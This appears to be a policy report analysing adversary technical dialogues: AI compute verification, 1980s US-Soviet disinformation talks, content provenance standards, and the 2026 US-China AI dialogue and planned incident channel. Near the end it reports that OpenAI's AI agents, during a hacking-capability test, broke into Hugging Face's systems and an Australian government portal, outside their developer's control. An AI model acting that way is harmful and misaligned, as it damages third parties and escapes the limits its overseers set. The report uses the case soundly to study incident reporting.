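Even perfect inspection of one site would not be enough, because an operator could divide a training run between several data centres. Inspectors would have to compare records across the country. A fixed compute limit also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If developers learn to get the same result with half the compute, a limit of 10²⁶ operations allows a model that would previously have needed twice as many.

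### Has anyone worked on this together?

None of the US–China dialogues described so far had a standing group on compute or verification. IDAIS came closest with the statement from its Venice meeting, which made a recommendation but did not provide a method. When Bucknall and colleagues looked for existing or proposed cooperation in this area, the Venice meeting was the only US–China example they gave.

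The official talks of 2026 did not fill the gap. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither the new US–China dialogue nor the planned incident channel has a means of verification. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation.

There may still be a private group working on compute. The dialogue on military AI that met in Thailand worked for years before its members described it to a reporter, and a group on compute would have more reason to keep quiet. But there is no known joint method for checking compute that could be compared with a treaty, as the seismologists' plans can be.

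### Why chips are the hardest subject

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, explicitly to protect its lead in AI. These restrictions complicate even the simplest step in checking a limit, which is declaring how many chips a country has. Suppose China declares 500,000 advanced foreign chips, while American records show legal sales of 300,000. The other 200,000 must have come through smugglers or resellers, and the chips' serial numbers would help American officials identify them. China could therefore lose its future supply by making an honest declaration. The Straits Times expected scrutiny of alleged chip smuggling to form part of the background to the November 2026 talks.

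A limit would also affect the two countries unequally, because the United States has far more computing power than China. A ceiling on the size of training runs would probably restrain American companies first. A freeze on the number of chips would hurt China more, because it would make China's disadvantage permanent. Even a device that looks neutral could favour one side. A chip that reports its location could help confirm a declaration, but it could also help Washington enforce its export controls.

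Organisers have understandable reasons to avoid the subject. IAPS was unsure whether export controls on China belong on the agenda of an unofficial dialogue and left the question out of its advice. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", so if he is right, there will be no treaty to verify for years.

Arguably, these difficulties are the reason to begin technical talks now. A government that does not know whether it could verify compliance with a limit has an excuse to refuse one, as the American and British governments had in the test-ban debate of 1982. The seismologists needed two decades to design their system. AI is developing much faster, so a government that waits for a political agreement to start the research may run out of time.

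A working group could make progress without anyone declaring a real chip. It could try to agree on how to estimate *u* and how closely a repeated stretch of training must match the original, using an imaginary data centre like the one above or old chips no longer under the controls. Its mandate, like the seismologists', could leave out the most political question, which here is who may buy what.

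This plan seems sensible, but it has weaknesses. Chinese participants would probably still raise export controls, as China did at the official talks in 2024. Experts who study how to detect violations also learn how to hide them, so their results would help a government that wanted to evade a limit. The group would also need members as committed as Sweden and Norway were among the seismologists. Singapore, which led much of the network's joint testing and has hosted Chinese and American scientists, might take that role, though it has not offered to do so for compute.

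| Channel | Continuity | Message transfer | Technical result | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes, from 2024 | Not tested between rivals: China is not a member | Yes among its members, as an official body | Three joint tests and guidance for evaluators | None shown |
| US–China working group on compute or verification | No group known | None known | None known | None known |

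## Talks about disinformation, 1985–2026

Disinformation is false information that somebody spreads on purpose. American and Soviet officials held regular talks about it in the late 1980s, after a quarrel over the origin of AIDS. These talks are the best-documented case of adversaries discussing disinformation. The subject seems unpromising for rivals because each accuses the other of producing disinformation and neither admits to doing so.

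### The AIDS story

In July 1983 the *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, claimed that the American military had created the AIDS virus as a weapon. The paper often printed material from the KGB, the Soviet security service. Hardly anyone noticed until October 1985, when the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* revived the story. Bailey, the State Department official responsible for countering such stories, wrote in *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (1987) that the story had since appeared in major newspapers in more than 50 countries.

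The KGB's part is well established. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* identifies a September 1985 KGB cable to the Bulgarian security service as the best evidence. Kramer's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* notes that the KGB enlisted the East German secret police, the Stasi, early on. A retired East German biophysicist, Jakob Segal, then gave the story a scientific form, arguing that researchers at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland, had spliced two existing viruses and tested the result on prisoners. Segal seems to have believed this. The KGB may not have invented the rumour, since Geissler and Sprinkle trace its earliest identifiable contributors to the West.

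Soviet virologists did not believe that the United States had developed the AIDS virus. When a reporter asked Viktor Zhdanov, the country's leading AIDS expert, about the claim in 1986, he called the question ridiculous and suggested that perhaps the Martians had done it. American and Soviet scientists therefore had no technical disagreement to settle, unlike the seismologists in 1959, and the remaining question was whether the Soviet government would stop printing a claim its own experts rejected.

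### A price on joint research

By 1987 AIDS was spreading in the Soviet Union, and Soviet doctors wanted to work with American researchers. The two countries' joint health committee met in the United States that April. *The forgotten process* (Cull, 2021) recounts that the American surgeon general, C. Everett Koop, told the Soviet delegation there would be no further cooperation on AIDS research unless the disinformation campaign ended.

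The disinformation did not end at once. In June, Charles Wick, who ran the US Information Agency (USIA), met Valentin Falin, the head of the Soviet press agency Novosti. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Glasnost and Dirty Tricks*, Falin told him that the United States had developed a poison gas that killed black people but not white people. Wick walked out. He then asked Secretary of State George Shultz and the White House to suspend all research cooperation with the Soviet Union, but they preferred to keep up diplomatic pressure.

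In August the State Department published a detailed exposé of Soviet disinformation, including the AIDS story. Gorbachev brought a marked copy to a meeting with Shultz in Moscow on 23 October and complained that it nourished hatred of his country. Shultz refused to apologise and called the AIDS story "bum dope".

A week later the government newspaper *Izvestia* published a disavowal from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Scientists Decry AIDS Charges* reports that Roald Sagdeev, the physicist also working with Americans on detecting warheads, told a news conference that no serious scientist had even hinted that the virus was artificial. He said the Academy "has never had anything to do with such accusations".

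On the day of the *Izvestia* article, another Soviet newspaper repeated the charges and defended its right to report different views. Radio Moscow broadcast an uncritical interview with Segal the following February. Soviet coverage had largely stopped by the summer of 1988, but the story kept appearing elsewhere. The KGB had also found other stories to spread. In 1987 Soviet media blamed the CIA for the mass suicide at Jonestown in Guyana and accused Americans of killing Latin American children for their organs.

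### Why the Soviet government backed down

Cull gives much of the credit to the link between disinformation and scientific cooperation. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications*, a study from the US National Defense University, credits publicity instead. It examines the interagency group that wrote the exposé, and argues that the group made lying more damaging to Moscow by showing foreign audiences how the KGB deceived them. The study places the clash with Shultz only three days before the Soviet promise to disavow the story, which makes the exposé look more decisive. But Shultz had already left Moscow by that date. The clash came a week before the promise, which was long enough for other considerations to matter.

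Neither explanation is complete. Koop's threat came six months before the disavowal, and in those months Falin defended a second, similar story. But the Soviet leadership did want the research. According to a State Department analysis, the charges persisted even though the Politburo had approved plans for more work on AIDS with Western experts. Gorbachev also hoped to sign a missile treaty in Washington that December, and a crude lie about the host was an obstacle he could easily remove. The KGB's foreign intelligence files might show which consideration mattered most, but they are closed.

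Koop's threat probably helped because the Americans could withhold something the Soviet government wanted, and because Moscow had little to lose by giving up the story. Such threats are risky. If Moscow had refused, both countries would have lost medical research that might have helped their patients. Koop's method also reverses the usual argument for technical channels, since the joint research was useful to diplomats mainly as something they could threaten to end.

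### The information talks

At a State Department lunch during the December 1987 summit, Wick raised disinformation with Gorbachev, who promised there would be no more lying and proposed regular talks. Wick also met the heads of Novosti, the news agency Tass and Soviet state broadcasting that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *USIA Chief Presses Drive on Soviet Disinformation*.

Cull dates the three formal rounds to February 1988, September 1988 and February 1990. At the first, in Washington, Wick raised disinformation in his opening remarks, which The Foreign Service Journal (2023) describes as a shaky start. Officials met their counterparts, while separate panels covered film, books, broadcasting and other media. An American participant, writing for Syracuse University's Newhouse School (2018), recalled that the sides were unevenly matched because American publishers and broadcasters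 faced Soviet officials in nearly every field. Both sides acknowledged that their media stereotyped each other, but they reached no major agreement.

The September round in Moscow was more productive. The Soviet government agreed to let Voice of America, the American state broadcaster it had long jammed, open an office in Moscow. Falin said the broadcaster's correspondent could start immediately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The delegations also discussed intellectual property and cultural centres.

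Their most original idea was an early-warning system. If embassy staff saw a false report about their country in the local media, they would alert the host government, which could arrange a prompt correction. Cull calls this a proposal, but the National Defense University study says the governments set up a fax line for instant complaints. By 1990, according to Cull, both sides had apparently kept a commitment to print corrections, and the delegations considered disinformation a minor problem. Neither account describes a particular complaint and its outcome, so it is hard to know how much the system was used.

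### Correcting textbooks

In 1977 American and Soviet educators began a smaller, more technical project to review how each country's school textbooks portrayed the other. Each team chose history and geography books, translated them, listed errors and then met the other team to hear its criticisms. Neither team was allowed to object to how the other country described itself.

At a meeting in Moscow in December 1979, the Soviet team complained that American books neglected the Soviet part in the Second World War and regularly got Lenin's first name wrong. The Americans complained that Soviet books repeated a claim that the United States had used biological weapons in Korea. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that same month, and the project stopped. The teams still published interim reports, and when they met again in Wisconsin in November 1987, they found that publishers had corrected many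 factual errors. But the stereotypes remained, with American textbooks still portraying Russia as a land of perpetual winter and Soviet ones still portraying America as ruled by big business.

Experts can correct a name or a date even when their governments are barely speaking. They have much less success resolving disputes over which facts are chosen and what readers conclude from them, and most political disputes about information are of this kind.

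### Falsehood or "information security"

The American definition of the problem excluded most of these disputes. The State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) distinguished propaganda, which reflects a government's perspective, from "active measures", which are deceptive and often covert. Under this definition, Washington could object to a forged letter or the AIDS story while defending Voice of America.

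Soviet officials also had broader complaints. In January 1986 one objected to *Rambo* and *Rocky IV*. At the Reykjavik summit that October, Alexander Yakovlev, the head of Soviet propaganda, complained that Voice of America had reported splits in the Politburo. Cull thinks the splits were real. Yakovlev, then, thought that even an accurate report could be harmful.

Russia and China have since taken a similar position at the United Nations under the name "information security". In 2011 they joined Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in proposing a code of conduct. It asked states to help curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines another country's stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". The clause did not require the information to be false. A revised draft in 2015 still included a promise not to use information technology to undermine another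 state's stability.

Western governments want any response to disinformation to protect free expression. The General Assembly adopted a similar position in a resolution passed without a vote in December 2021, but the Secretary-General reported the next year that states still had no common definition of disinformation. The UN cyber working group avoided the problem by concentrating on attacks against computers.

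Suppose a Western broadcaster accurately reports a protest in a Russian city and the protest spreads. A Western analyst would find no false statement in the report, but a Russian official could call it a threat to his country's stability and ask for its removal. A joint working group would disagree about whether the case belonged on its agenda before examining any evidence. If the group accepted the Russian definition, its Western members would be helping to censor the news.

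### Allies against rivals

The standing groups that now work on disinformation avoid this problem by admitting only friendly governments.

| Group | Founded | Members |
|---|---|---|
| NATO-accredited centre for strategic communications, Riga | 2014 | NATO countries and partners |
| European centre for countering hybrid threats, Helsinki | 2017 | EU and NATO countries |
| G7 Rapid Response Mechanism | 2018 | The G7 countries and the EU, with observers |
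| EU Rapid Alert System | 2019 | EU countries and institutions |

These groups exchange analyses of foreign campaigns and sometimes coordinate a public response. Russia and China belong to none of them and are usually the countries under discussion. The two countries cooperate with each other instead, including through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members signed an agreement on information security in 2009.

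Even allies disagree about disinformation. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office on foreign information manipulation, which he accused of censoring Americans. That September the department told European governments that it was ending agreements on joint responses signed under President Biden. In January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the Helsinki centre. Closing the office did not take the United States out of the G7 mechanism, but it removed the staff whose main job was to work with foreign partners on disinformation campaigns. European officials who wanted to discuss a Russian campaign with Washington therefore lost their usual counterparts.

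### Marking what machines make

Technical experts can avoid arguing about truth by asking only whether a machine made a picture, recording or text. Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have required two kinds of label on AI-generated content. One is visible or audible to the user. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the service that produced the content. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find one.

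Many Western companies use a voluntary standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how the file was made and a fingerprint of the file, like the one for checking model weights, and signs both with a secret cryptographic key. If someone alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches. But a screenshot usually drops the record, as it does the Chinese metadata, so a missing label doesn't show how a picture was made.

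Experts from rival states sit on the same standards committees. For example, the American and Chinese national standards bodies both belong to the international committee responsible for the JPEG image format, which has produced a standard for recording where an image came from. Engineers there can compare methods without deciding which government is lying. They would still have to settle how much these records may reveal about the person who made the image, since the same information can help to trace both forgers and dissidents.

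These committees discuss file formats, and neither government is publicly known to have used one to complain about a disinformation campaign. A label would not have helped against the AIDS story either, because people wrote it and a real newspaper printed it, and an honest label would have correctly shown that origin. Shared standards could be more useful in a crisis over a fake video. If a president's office signed its genuine recordings in a format the other side could check, foreign officials could quickly confirm a real statement and would have reason to doubt an unsigned one.

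### Disinformation talks on the four tests

No known group on disinformation has kept rivals in contact through a political breakdown. The textbook project lapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan, and the information talks began only after Reagan and Gorbachev had started meeting. From 1982, some Americans and Russians did talk by satellite in events called Spacebridges, which continued through some of the decade's worst years for US–Soviet relations. But these were public television broadcasts, and disinformation was at most an occasional topic.

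| Channel | Continuity | Message transfer | Technical result | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook project, 1977–1989 | No: meetings stopped from 1979 until after the 1985 summit | Yes, to publishers and education officials | Lists of errors, many of which publishers corrected | None shown outside education |
| Joint health committee and AIDS research, 1987 | Not tested by a breakdown; the Americans threatened to end the research | Yes, directly to the Soviet delegation | None needed: Soviet scientists already rejected the story | Probable: the threat helped to bring about the disavowal, along with publicity and the coming summit |
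| Information talks, 1988–1990 | Not tested: relations were improving | Yes, as official talks | An early-warning procedure, with no documented use | Some: a Voice of America office in Moscow and, apparently, printed corrections |
| Allied groups, from 2014 | Not tested between rivals: Russia and China are not members | Yes, among allies | Shared analyses of foreign campaigns | None shown on rivals |
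| Standards committees on marking content | Rivals take part, but not to discuss disinformation | None shown | Technical standards for recording a file's origin | None shown between rivals |

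## The return of official US–China AI talks, 2025–2026

After meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the United States and China held no more official AI talks until September 2026, just before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met for the second time that year. Similarly, Soviet and American officials began formal talks about disinformation only after Reagan and Gorbachev had started to meet.

The lapse lasted two years if it ended when Trump and Xi agreed on new talks in May 2026, and 28 months if it ended when officials met. The longer figure is the better measure of continuity, because the two sides could not use the talks to exchange messages until officials met.

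### Unofficial talks during the lapse

Several unofficial dialogues, including IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua series, continued in the meantime. In a Brookings podcast in mid-2026, two American members of the Brookings–Tsinghua series were still discussing the chances of renewed official talks.

A Track 1.5 dialogue took place in Beijing in August 2026, after the two leaders had agreed to resume official talks and about a month before their officials met. It could have helped those officials prepare, but it came too late to influence the decision to talk.

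Participants in the unofficial dialogues said the Trump administration engaged with them less than its predecessor had. People who run such dialogues seldom volunteer that a government is giving them less attention, so this account is more credible than most of what they say about their influence. It also matches the experience of IDAIS, whose known briefings of officials all took place in China. Scott Kennedy's view that Track 2 can buy time but cannot fill a vacuum is consistent with it too.

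By then, former American officials were arguing that official talks were in the United States' own interest. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, they said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China would presumably learn similar things about the United States.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed to the new talks at their summit in Beijing in May. Officials first met in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges at that round as candid, in-depth and constructive. On 24 September, Yicai's *商务部* (2026) quoted a spokesman for China's commerce ministry as calling the meeting the first AI dialogue held under the trade mechanism.

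The leaders of the dialogue also came from the trade talks. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, names them as He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. Diplomats and national security officials had led the delegations in Geneva in 2024.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a summary of the leaders' agreements late on the last evening, and China published its own the next day. The passages on AI are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American wording. The Chinese wording comes from the foreign ministry and from *Urgent* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

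| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Incident channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
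| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence". The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough in these steps, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

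In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

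### Talking through the chip dispute

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet again, the Trump administration announced new chip restrictions. Existing rules limited direct sales of advanced AI chips to China. The new ones aimed to stop Chinese companies from using such chips in data centres abroad, where they can rent computing time without buying hardware. China threatened countermeasures the next day.

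The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November anyway, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Chinese account of the meeting called for closer coordination on AI risks and did not mention chips. In Geneva two years earlier, Chinese delegates had made American restrictions their main complaint.

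The talks also continued despite a dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but American developers accuse Chinese competitors of distilling American models without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of this in January 2025.

Distillation may complicate the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects. Testers send a model thousands of questions and record its answers to learn what it can do, and someone trying to copy the model does much the same. The two governments can exchange descriptions of tests without raising this problem, but they would have much more trouble agreeing to test each other's models.

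The new AI dialogue has not yet been through a real breakdown in relations, and it may not survive one. Beijing cancelled talks in August 2022 to punish Washington, but in November 2026 both leaders wanted to show that they were getting on.

### Human control of military decisions

Bessent discussed the Shenzhen meeting in a CNBC interview after the trip. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

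The two rules can apply differently to the same weapon. Suppose a ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile because a sailor would react too slowly. Nobody takes part in the decision to fire, so the gun breaks the rule about "any military decisions", but it probably does not break the rule about major actions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

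It is also unclear how much Xi agreed to. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", which need not refer to weapons. Both governments endorsed the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The much broader agreement Bessent described is supported only by his own account.

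Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. A human would then take part in every decision without really controlling it. Liao also complained that there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. The unofficial dialogues on military AI had worked through such scenarios for years but published very little of that work, which may have contributed to the gap he describes.

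### Did the dialogue meet again in November?

Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November. United Daily News reported that they had confirmed it for the 27th, and that their teams had met several times in person and online to prepare the agenda, topics and list of participants. No other source gives that date. On 23 November Brookings held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel. The next day Abiri (2026) proposed that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin. A caption beside the article still described the next round as due in November.

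There is no known public report that the session took place. The officials may have met without announcing it or postponed the meeting. One could also count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, but it would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists because the presidents had an hour to cover everything, including Iran, trade and AI.

Other parts of the same trade mechanism are better documented. The Board of Trade, which the leaders had agreed to in May, first met by video on 13 November. Its agriculture working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced the meeting a day later, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. Farm trade is easier to discuss than AI, and neither side minds publicity about it.

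The incident channel seems to have advanced slowly too. In September, both governments said they had agreed to establish it. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times described an agreement "in principle to explore" such a mechanism and said it remained unclear what the mechanism would cover and how it would work.

### What an incident channel needs

Bessent wants the US and China to have an incident channel, an agreed line through which either government could promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own AI models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

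The channel needs contacts who are available at any hour and authorized to send a message. Finance officials negotiated it, but they are unlikely to know what a runaway program is doing on a network. Technical staff would know more but may not be able to speak for their government. The UN directory for cyber incidents deals with this by listing diplomatic and technical contacts separately. An AI channel also needs a quick way to reach the companies, because most serious incidents will start in systems they run.

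The two sides then have to decide what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times before the Shenzhen summit, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. If the threshold is too low, officials will receive so many alerts that they stop reading them, but a high one may exclude the ambiguous cases where a warning would help most. The governments could define the threshold by how much damage was done, whether a system escaped its developer's control, or how likely the other side is to mistake the event for an attack. The last option fits Bessent's stated aim of preventing misunderstandings most closely.

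A standard form would save time. It might include the time the incident began, the kinds of systems affected, the network addresses involved, what the sender has done to stop it, and how certain the sender is. Officials could translate the fixed parts in advance. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams found that even their lists of important AI terms differed, so an improvised message could easily be misunderstood.

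Receiving an alert does not oblige a government to reply, so the two governments could promise to acknowledge one within an hour and to send a fuller answer within a day, even if only to say that they are still investigating. Such a promise could not guarantee honesty, but it would make silence easier to interpret. Without it, the sender cannot tell whether the other side is hiding something, is waiting for instructions or has not seen the alert.

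Governments will also want to protect their secrets. Warning the other side that an experimental model has broken into a network reveals that the model can do so, and asking about an intrusion reveals that the victim has noticed it, and perhaps how. The governments could limit alerts to what the other side needs to protect itself, and agree not to publish them or use them as grounds for sanctions. The promise about sanctions would be hard to keep if an alert mentioned chips that a company was not supposed to have.

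### Would the Hugging Face intrusion have triggered an alert?

An incident in July 2026 provides a good test. Hugging Face is an American company whose website lets developers worldwide share AI models and data, and Chinese companies publish models there. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

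Whether this would have triggered an alert depends on the threshold.

| Possible threshold | Would it apply? |
|---|---|
| Damage in the other country | Probably not: there is no known damage in China |
| A system acts outside its developer's control | Yes, once OpenAI knew that the agents were its own |
| The other side might mistake the event for an attack on itself | Probably not, since the target was an American company |
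| A "serious" incident involving one's own models | The sender could justify either answer |

Under Bessent's wording, Washington could have called the incident serious and sent a warning, or called it a domestic matter that Hugging Face had already made public. A government in this position has good reason to keep quiet, because an alert would reveal to its main rival that a leading American company had lost control of its agents. Only a threshold based on loss of control would clearly have required a warning.

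Timing would have been a problem under any threshold. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Until then, the American government had nothing accurate to report. A government can use a channel to report an incident only after the company involved has detected it and told that government.

Now suppose that the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, and that Chinese investigators had traced the intrusion to servers in the United States and used the channel on 12 July to ask for an explanation. American officials would have replied, truthfully, that they had ordered no attack and did not know who had, but they would have said the same if they had ordered one. A direct question might have led OpenAI to check its systems sooner. Even so, Beijing might have waited days to be told that an American company's programs had attacked the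 power company on their own during a test, and that explanation would have been hard to believe.

The Straits Times reported that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country. He still thought a hotline would be a step in the right direction. Such a breach is plausible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents also hacked into an Australian government data portal.

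American officials could make their denial more credible by sending technical evidence, such as the agents' network addresses and records of their actions. The addresses would let Chinese engineers block the agents immediately, whatever they believed about American motives. Fuller records would make it easier to believe that the incident was an accident, but would reveal how the agents work. In 2024, the Americans in the Thailand dialogue had made a similar point about weapons accidents.

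### Calls that nobody answered

Earlier crisis lines between the two countries give some reason for doubt. In April 2001 an American reconnaissance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. The two defence ministries set up a direct telephone link in 2008. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The Pentagon said afterwards that China had refused its request for a call between the defence ministers.

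The equipment worked in 2023, so the refusal was political. Chinese officials may also hesitate to speak in a crisis before the leadership has decided what to say. Some analysts add that Beijing dislikes crisis lines in principle, because it thinks they encourage American forces to take risks near China.

An AI channel could avoid part of this problem. After an accident, both governments may want help, and technical staff can pass on a network address without waiting for a political decision. But when the first message arrives, the two sides may not yet know that it was an accident. If Beijing suspects an attack, it may treat an American call about AI as it treated the call about the balloon.

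Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials could send routine test messages and practise with invented incidents like the one above. They would at least learn who answers and how long a fuller reply takes.

### Why the talks came back

Trade diplomacy best explains the form and timing of the talks. Trade negotiators led them, the first session took place during trade negotiations, and the May and September agreements both came at summits that also dealt with tariffs. Trump and Xi would almost certainly have met in 2026 even without any concern about AI. They needed subjects on which they could show progress, and a dialogue is easy to agree to.

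Trade alone does not explain why the two sides chose to discuss AI safety, since chips would have been the more obvious subject for trade negotiators. Before the May summit, Claude Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could carry out cyberattacks, and the Hugging Face intrusion followed in July. Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in the talks before the September summit. The order of events suggests that alarm influenced the agenda, though no official has said on record that the July intrusion led to the channel.

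Trump's confidence in the American lead may also have given him more leeway to approve discussions with China, a view the Straits Times attributed to Kyle Chan of Brookings. This is plausible, but it implies that Trump might lose interest in talks if China caught up.

The evidence that expert dialogues laid the groundwork is weaker. Experts had discussed the relevant problems, such as accidents of unclear origin, and American officials could have taken the idea of a channel from that work. But they could just as well have taken it from nuclear hotlines or the UN directory, and participants in the dialogues say this administration engaged with them less. Nobody has produced a memo or an official's recollection that connects the dialogues to the decision.

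The history of the Geneva talks supports this ranking. In 2023, too, a summit and public alarm about a new kind of AI led to an agreement on official talks, and expert dialogues were already under way. The governments met once and stopped, while the expert dialogues continued but did not bring the officials back for more than two years.

Attaching AI to the trade talks has advantages, because the negotiators meet often and can go straight to their presidents. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue could end too. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who took part in the unofficial talks, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can handle disputes without the presidents. So far the AI dialogue has depended on the presidents for almost everything, and their next meeting is due in Miami in December.

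| Channel | Continuity | Message transfer | Technical result | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI dialogue, 2026 | No: 28 months without a session before September 2026; the November round unconfirmed | Yes, directly between governments | None known | An agreement to set up an incident channel |
| Incident channel | Not tested: not known to be in operation | None known | No published threshold or message form | None shown |
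| Unofficial AI dialogues during the lapse | Yes | Weaker on the American side, on participants' word | Statements, research priorities and testing practices, with no known official use | Not shown to have caused the return of official talks |
| Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing, August 2026 | Met after the leaders' agreement and before the first official session | Possible, through the officials present | None known | None shown |
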